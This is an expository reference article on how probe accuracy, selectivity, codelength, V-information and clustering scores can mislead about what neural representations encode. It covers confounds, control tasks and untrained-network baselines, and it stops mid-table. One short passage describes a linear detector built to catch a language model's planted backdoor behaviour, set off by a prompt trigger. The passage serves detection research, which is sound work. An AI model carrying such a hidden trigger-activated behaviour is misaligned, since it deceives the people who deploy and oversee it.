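# The Validity of Probing and Clustering Metrics for Learned Representations

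## What do probe accuracy and clustering scores measure?

Probing and clustering are two common ways to find out what a neural network has learned. A network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, called a vector. That vector is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input at that layer, and the network that computes it is the encoder. A vector may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the photograph showed a dog. Researchers therefore use a second, simpler procedure to analyze the vectors. In probing, they train a small model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from its representation. In clustering, they use an algorithm to sort the representations into groups and look at which inputs ended up together.

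Several fields rely on these scores. Interpretability researchers use probes as evidence that a language model represents grammar, geography or truth. Vision researchers rate image encoders by how well a probe on their output classifies the object in an image. Neuroscientists call the same method decoding and use it to predict what an animal perceives or does from recordings of its neurons. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) draws this parallel. Single-cell biologists probe and cluster representations of gene activity to see whether an encoder has captured a cell's type or state.

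### Training and scoring a probe

A researcher might want to know whether a layer of a language model holds the sentiment of a product review. She collects a few thousand reviews labelled positive or negative, runs each one through the model and stores that layer's vector. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. She trains the probe on some of the vectors and scores it on the held-out rest, because a probe can fit its training examples without learning a pattern that holds for new ones.

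The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the representation *h* by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving *w·h + b*. It labels a review "positive" if this value is high and "negative" if it is low. The weights *w* define one direction in the space of representations, and the probe succeeds if positive and negative reviews lie at different places along it. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also draw curved boundaries.

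Researchers had trained classifiers on word embeddings in 2015, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), but the name "probe" and the thermometer comparison come from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio placed probes at many depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to identify the object in an image. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 77% around the middle of the network, and 31% at the deepest point measured.

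A linear probe can identify an object more accurately from a network's deep layers than from the pixels, even though the deep layers cannot contain more information about the object. Each layer can only work with what the previous layer passes on. Alain and Bengio explain the difference with two versions of one photograph of a lion, the image itself and a printout of the file as code. Both contain the same information, but a person facing the lion could use only the image in time to react. A linear probe measures how accessible a property is, so a poor score does not mean that the information is missing.

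Researchers report the success of a probe in one of three numbers. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. It depends on how common each class is: if nine reviews in ten are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate. AUROC avoids this. It uses the probe's raw sum instead of its yes-or-no answer, and it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher sum than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For quantities such as the latitude of a city, the usual number is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts:

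R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

An R² of 1 means the probe's predictions are exact, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. On held-out data, R² can fall below zero.

### Three numbers from a clustering

Clustering algorithms group vectors that lie close together, without using labels. What counts as a group depends on the algorithm. Some find compact balls around a centre, while others follow long chains of neighbouring points. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), which ran the methods on 42 real data sets, treats each as having its own implicit definition of a cluster. There is no agreed definition, and *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that whether a clustering is good depends on the aim, which the researcher has to state. In probing, by contrast, every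 held-out example has a label against which the probe's prediction can be checked.

If the researcher has labels, she can measure how well the groups agree with them. She cannot simply count correct answers, because the groups are numbered arbitrarily, so nothing ties "group 3" to "dog", and there may be more groups than labels. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) starts from this problem. Label-agreement scores therefore compare how the clustering and the labels group the inputs.

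Measuring the separation between groups requires no labels. The best-known measure is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1, for a point in the wrong group, to 1, for a point deep inside a tight, isolated group. Researchers also compute it on labelled classes instead of the groups an algorithm found. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) lists cluster shape, differences in density and, above all, very unequal cluster sizes as factors that can distort the average score.

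The third number is how many groups there are. The researcher sets it in advance for some algorithms. For others, it follows from settings such as how close two points must be to count as neighbours, or she tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best separation. A count that matches the number of known classes is weak evidence, since ten groups can each mix points from several of the ten classes. Conversely, *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) points out that the grouping closest to the true one may have the "wrong" number of clusters.

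### What counts as a high score

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. To answer, we need a null baseline, the score we would expect if the claimed structure were absent. The most lenient baseline is random guessing. A stricter one is the score of a classifier that uses only simple features of the input, not the network's representations.

Garg shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A linear probe on the model's representations predicts whether each square is black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, compared with 46% for guessing. Discs change colour when the opponent captures them, so keeping track of the board requires keeping track of captures. But a classifier that uses only who placed each disc, and ignores every capture, is right 80% of the time, so the probe's 74% is no evidence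 that the model tracks captures. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe reaches 99% against a baseline of 81%, which suggests that the model does track captures.

The same paper includes a biological example in which two quite different probe scores represent similar improvements over a baseline, relative to the best possible score. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene counts from single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The probe had an R² of 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. The baseline used sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement, and had an R² of 0.60 on the first data set and 0.13 on the second. Garg then estimated the best score that the full input would allow. The probe closed 57% of the gap between the baseline and that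 estimate on the first data set and 52% on the second.

### Four claims that share one score

Researchers usually infer from a high score that the network has organised its representation by the property in question. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) describe the inference that if a linear probe can predict a factor, the model has learned that factor as an axis of its representation. Belinkov found that researchers use good probe scores to stand for the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. Such language can mean at least four separate claims.

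The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the representation better than the null baseline. The probe's score on held-out data directly supports this claim.

The stronger claim that training put the property there requires a comparison with an untrained network or with the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, call a model of the world "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it from the input data. They give the example of a table of which words occur near which others. It already contains a rough linear map of gender and of countries with their capitals, so a network that receives this table could have these directions without having learned much. Untrained layers can also improve a probe's accuracy. When Alain and Bengio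 probed a digit classifier before training, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

A linear probe cannot show that a property is a main axis of the representation, meaning one of the chief ways in which the vectors differ from each other. If a single direction tracks the property perfectly but carries 1% of the variance, the probe will find that direction and ignore the other 99%. The reverse R² measures the main axes by calculating how much of the representation's variance the properties predict. Kutluozen and colleagues trained two versions of a small network to recover a pair of hidden coordinates, one of them with a penalty on large weights. Probes recovered the coordinates from both with a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Clustering is more sensitive than probing to how much variance a property explains, because distances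 between vectors add up over all directions, so a perfectly decodable property in a low-variance direction may not show up in the clusters.

The last claim is that the model uses the property. Li and colleagues describe a representation with two parts, where one part holds the property and the later layers use only the other. A probe for the property would succeed, but the property would have no effect on the network's output. Evidence of use comes from intervening on the model. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to continue product reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. Holding that neuron at zero produced negative continuations, and holding it at one produced positive ones.

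Some purposes don't require all four claims. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "the model uses this property" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support, but they also describe a case where decodability was enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a linear detector for a language model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Such a detector can work without anyone knowing how the model computes its behaviour, but it still has to detect the right property, and even the most modest of the four claims requires checking this.

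### Validity, and a probe for green grass

A score is valid if it measures what it is named after. The term comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates validity from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. A ruler with its first two centimetres sawn off is reliable because it gives the same height every time, but that height is wrong, and averaging many readings does not correct the error.

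One of their examples is a kind of model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The models are supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predict costs. Costs depend on how ill a patient is and how easily they can get treatment, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Access to care is a confound here, meaning a feature that varies with the property of interest and can produce the score without it.

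Confounds affect probes in the same way. Suppose a held-out set contains 500 photographs of animals and 500 of vehicles. Most of the animals stood in meadows and most of the vehicles on tarmac, so 475 of the animal pictures have a green background and 475 of the vehicle pictures have a grey one. Suppose also that the encoder represents only the average colour of a picture. A linear probe for "animal or vehicle" will then answer "animal" for green and "vehicle" for grey, and it will be right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, or 95%. Repeating the experiment with other random splits of the data gives about 95% again, so the score is reliable, but it is a valid measure only of background colour.

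Her held-out photographs did not reveal the problem, because they came from the same meadows. The 50 pictures in which object and background disagree would have revealed it, since the probe gets all of them wrong. A better baseline would have too, because a classifier that sees only the average colour also scores 95%. The null baseline for this collection is therefore 95%, not the 50% that guessing gives.

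Clustering would not have revealed the problem to her either. An algorithm would find two compact, well-separated groups, matching the number of classes, and 95% of the photographs would be in the group where their class is the majority. The scores agree because the background produces all of them. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about predicting crime: two models that both use arrests as a measure of crime will tend to make similar predictions, which gives false reassurance.

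Real encoders register far more than colour, but they are also affected by backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured this dependence by pasting objects onto new backgrounds and comparing a classifier's accuracy when the background came from the same class with its accuracy when the background was random. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects and filled in the holes. Six representative image models still classified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. Showing the object without its natural surroundings lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. So the models rely mostly on the object, but a probe trained on their representations can use evidence from both the object and the background.

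No score computed from the labels alone can show whether a probe's output depends only on the labeled property or also on another one. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be the same for the food. One probe outputs *T*. Another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*, so it gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the others. Both probes rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the second probe's output changes when only the praise for the food changes.

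Klein then tested real probes for this with reviews in which opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Among probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the effect, which suggests that the probe's training data was the main cause. Across the four pairs of properties Klein tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the confound ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing the probe with the highest AUROC does not reliably protect against the confound.

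## Can a probe score well by learning the task itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from the labels rather than how the encoder organised the representation. For example, a probe might be trained for part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling every word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, such as determiner for *the*. If the probe can identify a word from its representation, it can memorise one tag per word during training. It would then tag most of a text correctly even if the encoder treated nouns and verbs alike.

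Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal a probe of this kind, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences and the stored tags still apply. A more flexible probe can store more tags. A linear probe that sorts vectors of 1,024 numbers into 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while a neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million.

### Random tags for every word

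Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on tags that follow no grammar to measure how much the probes can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its lowest layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and two higher layers adjust that vector to the context. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists tagged by hand.

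For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the collection one of the 45 tags, sampling the tags according to their real frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If *dog* is assigned "preposition", it is a preposition in every training and held-out sentence, regardless of context. A probe can learn these tags because they are consistent, but it has to learn them word by word, because knowing the tag of *dog* doesn't help predict the tag of *cat*. It can only guess the tag of a word that never occurred in training.

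Training the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones gives two accuracies. Their difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for ELMo's first context-dependent layer were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
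| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. On the random tags, the large multilayer probe beats the ordinary linear probe by more than 20 percentage points, and adding a second hidden layer raises its accuracy only slightly further, to 93.2%. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but does not prove that it did. The linear probe has this problem too, since it reached 71.2% accuracy on the random tags, which have nothing to do with grammar.

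Each word's random tag has to be drawn only once. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, every probe would have scored at chance level on held-out sentences, however much it could memorise.

Researchers at the time mostly tried to restrain their probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. It did not help here. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the large one-layer probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. But the number of weights is a poor guide to what a probe can memorise. The 10-unit probe has about 11,000 weights, a quarter as many as the linear probe, and still learned more of the random tags.

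A selective probe can miss some of the information in a representation. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. Their control task randomly assigned each word type to point to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe found 89.0% of the real links with a selectivity of 6.6, and a multilayer probe found 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. The representation may well encode some of the additional links in a form that the simple probe cannot read, but selectivity does not measure how many.

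Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different ELMo layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from the first context-dependent layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity to tag them.

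### Sending the labels as a message

A researcher who uses selectivity has to search for a probe that is small enough not to memorise and large enough to do the task. To avoid that search, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. They kept ELMo, the Penn Treebank and a large probe with two hidden layers, which reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones.

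Nobody sends anything in practice, but the calculation follows an imagined exchange between Alice, who has the labels, and Bob, who does not:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without any prediction. With 45 possible tags, each label costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
3. Both train the probe on these labels. They started from the same weights and used the same data, so they now have identical probes.
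4. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.01 bits for a probability of 99%, 1 bit for 50% and 6.6 bits for 1%.
5. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice sends the next block. The blocks end at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% of the data and so on, up to 25%, 50% and 100%.

For *n* labels with *K* possible values, where *t₁* is the size of the first block, the total is

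L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | representation)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

The real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 515. Final accuracy depends only on how good the probe is at the end of training, whereas codelength adds up its mistakes along the way. Suppose a text uses 1,000 different words, ten times each, and a coin flip gives each word one of two labels. The label for a word's first occurrence then takes one bit on average, because nothing sent earlier helps predict it. The message therefore averages at least 1,000 bits, even though a probe that has seen every word ends up with perfect accuracy. If the labels instead follow a rule that is easy to read from the representation, a few dozen examples may be enough to learn it, and all later labels take almost no bits.

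Voita and Titov also calculated codelength in another way, in which Alice sends the weights of a trained probe and then the labels. She sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require, so a probe that works with few, roughly set weights has a short codelength. The total was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags without a probe. Training for a short code also removes units the probe doesn't need. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 on the real tags, and to 272 and 260 on the random tags. So the accuracies of 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones come from probes of very different complexity.

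The contrast is greatest at ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context. There the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The random tags are easier to predict without context because a word's random tag never changes, while *love* can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The code for the real tags was still shorter, at 163 kilobits against 267. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten.

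Codelength therefore handles memorisation better than accuracy does, but it does not guard against confounds, because a confound can also follow a simple rule. For example, the probe in the first section that separated animals from vehicles by a green or grey background would have a very short code.

### The objection that a representation adds no information

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy. If probing is supposed to find out how much a representation *R* reveals about a tag *T*, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

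I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone sees the representation, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in bits as above, can never be lower than *H(T | R)*. A better probe's error is closer to this minimum, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

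Under this definition, *I(T; R)* cannot exceed *I(T; S)*, because the encoder computes the representation from the sentence *S*. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no calculation on some data can increase the information the data carry about something else. Pimentel and colleagues add one mild assumption, that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two quantities are equal. The language model BERT therefore holds exactly as much information about grammar as the text it reads. The same is true of any other encoder that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT.

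They also objected to control tasks directly. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it seems odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. The random tags also remove all ambiguity, unlike any real linguistic task. They instead proposed control functions, which reduce a representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word, and measured how much information the full representation adds. The dispute over controls mattered less in practice than it seemed to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the errors in the two approaches and found that both are small when the probe fits its two tasks about equally well. Belinkov summarises that paper as showing that the two criteria are almost equivalent.

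The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues show why mutual information is hard to use for this purpose. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it left 0.13 bits more uncertainty. By the theorem, BERT's vector cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText's, because the word can be recovered from it. A third kind of vector, which only numbers the words, identifies each word just as fastText does, but it left 0.64 bits of uncertainty in English. The experiments therefore measured how much information a probe could extract after training on a limited amount of text, rather than how much was present. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers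 should rigorously define "ease of extraction".

### Limiting the decoder

One such definition had appeared a few months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the message contains the enemy's plans in full, because unlimited computation could break the cipher. To a reader who cannot break it, the message is useless. They therefore measure information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

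I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

*H_V(Y | X)* is the average error, in bits, of the best method in *V* that uses *X*, and *H_V(Y)* is the average error of the best method that doesn't use *X*. If *V* contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of *Y*, so the R² of a linear probe is a special case.

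The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. If the input is two coin flips and the label records whether they match, no linear probe on the flips can do better than even odds, so the linear V-information is zero. If a network layer then computes a number that is 1 when the flips match and 0 when they do not, a linear probe on that number is always right, and the linear V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. In this sense a layer can create usable information, which is what Alain and Bengio observed when their probes did better on deep layers than on pixels.

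In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A table that assigns a different whole number to every sentence has as much mutual information with any property as BERT does, but the two are not equally useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that researchers never wanted a probe to measure mutual information. They treat the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property, and argue that researchers should choose *V* for reasons outside the theory.

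A limited decoder can still memorise. If the methods in *V* can look up a tag for each word, the result of that lookup counts as usable information. Conditional probing controls for this by giving two probes the word's identity as a context-free word vector. One probe also receives the representation under study, while the other receives zeros in its place. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds to the word vector.

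Subtracting the score of a probe on word vectors from the score of a probe on the representation can understate what the representation adds to the word vectors. Suppose a representation holds the tag only for ambiguous words. Such words are fairly rare, so the representation would score worse than plain word vectors and the difference would be negative, even though the representation supplies the information that the word vectors lack.

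Conditional probing also clarified how ELMo's two context-dependent layers compare. Plain subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half the gap had come from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the first layer stayed slightly ahead despite its lower selectivity. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade towards the top. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors faded, while the rest persisted into much deeper layers.

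V-information is based on the best probe in the set, no matter how many examples it takes to find it, whereas codelength increases with the number of examples the probe needs. Both depend on the type of probe the researcher chooses, so neither gives a single value for how much information a representation contains about a property.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption on the language model GPT-2. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, it should stay the same when random weights replace GPT-2's trained ones. They compared a linear probe, a multilayer probe and prompting, which uses no separate classifier. In prompting, GPT-2's weights stay frozen while training adjusts 200 artificial words in front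 of the sentence so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, by 13 points for the linear probe and by 67 for prompting, which then scored barely above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag. To learn the random tags, a method has to recognise each word, and a trained GPT-2 makes this easier.

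Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can recognise words in the representation. An encoder that makes words harder to identify will lower control accuracy and raise selectivity, even if it represents grammar no better. For example, in the ELMo comparison, the linear probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first context-dependent layer to about 65% on the second. This drop accounts for the second layer's whole advantage in selectivity, because the probe's accuracy on the real task was also lower there. Selectivity is more informative for comparing probes on one representation than for comparing representations.

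Selectivity can mislead even in comparisons between probes. Prompting has the lowest selectivity in the table, but on the real tags it learned almost nothing from an untrained GPT-2. Li, Cotterell and Sachan take this as a sign that prompting contributes the least knowledge of its own. They do not know why it fails so completely there, but suggest that it may work by adjusting the model's internal processing, which random weights would disrupt.

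### What probing studies do now

Control tasks have become routine. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a basic check on any probe, and some researchers now report it in place of accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines decodability as the selectivity of a linear probe and tracks it for twelve properties while two language models train. The results show how hard selectivity is to interpret. It stayed negative for two properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both vary with the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word. For some numerical properties, selectivity rose above 1. R² itself cannot exceed 1, so the control probe's R² must have been negative, and subtracting it increased the score.

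The best recent controls randomise whatever the probe could exploit in the particular task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate at that position but removes any other link between the states and their labels.

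In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) counted a probe as successful only if it also passed a control task. He trained multilayer probes on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often the right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses. On a task about the colours of objects, six probes scored above 82%, but he rejected all six because the control showed that their scores depended on how often each answer occurs. There are few common colours, so a fixed list of ten will usually include the right one.

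Researchers tend to rely on a simple probe when no suitable control exists. Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes language models for the number of times a character occurs. It argues that memorised word labels would not help with that task, and it uses a single linear layer to limit the probe's capacity to memorise.

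Researchers also still use codelength and V-information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies codelength to a model that forecasts time series and combines it with a control task, on which a good probe should not shorten the message. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts V-information because it puts different comparisons on the same scale, in bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses block-by-block codes in a broader theory of information for observers with limited computing power.

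Some papers also use the term "control task" for a weaker control. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites Hewitt and Liang for a control task that shuffles image labels at random. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives every question in a multiple-choice test a random answer from A to D. If each image or question occurs only once, no probe of any size can predict the random labels of held-out examples better than by guessing. Control accuracy will therefore be close to chance, and "selectivity" will just be the probe's margin over chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which shuffles labels between whole sequences, control accuracy on one task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, where the baseline was 50%.

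Shuffling can still reveal mistakes such as test examples that leaked into the training data, but it does not measure memorisation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffling with a more demanding comparison, in which a second classifier predicts the same labels from the frequencies of short character strings in the text, without access to the language model's representations. If this classifier scores as well as the probe, the wording of the text is enough to explain the probe's score.

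## Can an untrained network pass the same test?

A control task keeps the encoder and randomises the labels. Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the encoder's trained weights with random ones. If a probe scores as well on this untrained network as on the trained one, training cannot explain the score.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network trained to build promising drug molecules. Linear probes could predict the molecules' physical and chemical properties from the network's representations, which suggested that it had learned chemistry. The researchers then ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, using the same 32,054 molecules, and the scores hardly changed. The probes could decode the properties because of the architecture and the way the input describes each atom. Training had changed the network, since only the trained version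 could generate good molecules that chemists could synthesise. The probe scores did not reflect that change, so the researchers did not count high scores as evidence of learned chemistry.

### Why random features are often enough

Each unit of an untrained layer computes a random function of the input. A linear probe learns a weighted sum of these functions, and if there are enough different functions, some weighted sum approximates almost any smooth property of the input. For example, a sum of a thousand random waves can closely follow the outline of a hill if the weights are right, even though a single random wave looks nothing like it.

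Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition, based on work on random features that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. Suppose a probe has to predict *k* properties from *d* random features, and no feature ever exceeds *K* in size. Let *R* measure how hard the properties are to build from such features. More exactly, *R* is the typical size of the weights that would reproduce a property perfectly if every possible random feature were available. The proposition requires

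d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe on that many features predicts the properties with mean squared errors that sum to at most ε.

The proof treats the network's *d* features as a random sample from all possible random features. A weighted average over all possible features gives each property exactly, and the sample average approximates it. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d for each property, or kK²R²/d for all k properties together. The chance that the total squared error exceeds ε is at most this total bound divided by ε, which gives the formula. For two properties with K = 1 and R² = 4, 800 features are enough for a total squared error of at most 0.1 with a 10% risk of failure. Many image encoders produce representations of about that size.

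An untrained network may still fail some tests, because *R* can be enormous. The position of a bright square is a fairly simple function of the pixels, but whether a photograph shows a dog is a complicated one, for which the formula may require more features than any real network has. The proposition also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and a probe still has to find them from a limited number of examples. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the performance of untrained networks of ordinary size as an open question to be settled by experiment.

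### A stricter definition and three diagnostics

If a good probe score is compatible with random weights, a researcher who believes that a network is organised around certain properties needs a stronger criterion. Kutluozen and colleagues define a *linear world model* as a representation *f(x)* of the input *x* that has the form

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + e(x)

Here *z(x)* holds the properties, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. *W* is a matrix of weights and μ is a constant. The remainder *e(x)* is uncorrelated with the properties, and its variance is at most σ² times the variance of *Wz*. If σ² is small, the representation is nearly a linear function of the properties. The definition depends on the list of properties, so a network could satisfy it for one list but not another.

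Forward R² cannot test this definition, as an example with two properties shows. Suppose a representation has 100 entries. Two of them are the properties themselves, and the other 98 are curved functions of the input that are uncorrelated with the properties. Every entry has a variance of 1. A probe can give one entry a weight of 1 and ignore the rest, so forward R² is exactly 1. But the properties predict only 2 of the 100 units of variance, so reverse R² is 0.02. For *k* properties and *M* other entries with variance *s²*, the general formula is

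reverse R² = k / (k + s²M)

If each of the other 98 entries had a variance of only 0.01, reverse R² would rise to 0.67 and forward R² would still be 1.

Kutluozen and colleagues took reverse R² from neuroscience, where researchers predict the activity of neurons from the units of an artificial network and then predict the units from the neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two scores into one that is low whenever either is low.

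An intermediate reverse R² is hard to interpret alone because twelve properties can account for at most twelve directions of a representation. If the variance is spread over hundreds of directions, even a perfect arrangement will score well below 1. The maximum score is the share of variance in the *r* directions with the most variance, where *r* is the number of independent properties. Dividing reverse R² by this maximum gives the share of the attainable variance that the properties account for.

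Spectral concentration, the second diagnostic, measures how well the properties predict the directions with the most variance, weighting each direction equally. Kutluozen and colleagues take the top *r* directions, rescale them to have equal variance, and compute the average fraction of that variance that the properties predict.

They also measure transfer by training a probe on images in one visual style and testing it on images with the same layout but a different style. If the probe relies on patterns that occur only in the first style, its predictions will get worse.

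### Three networks with the same probe score

To check the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the two properties exactly. They picked random points in a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers with random cosine waves, and fed these to a small network. The first section of this reference compared two trained versions of that network. Adding the untrained version gives the following results for networks with 1,024 units:

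| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
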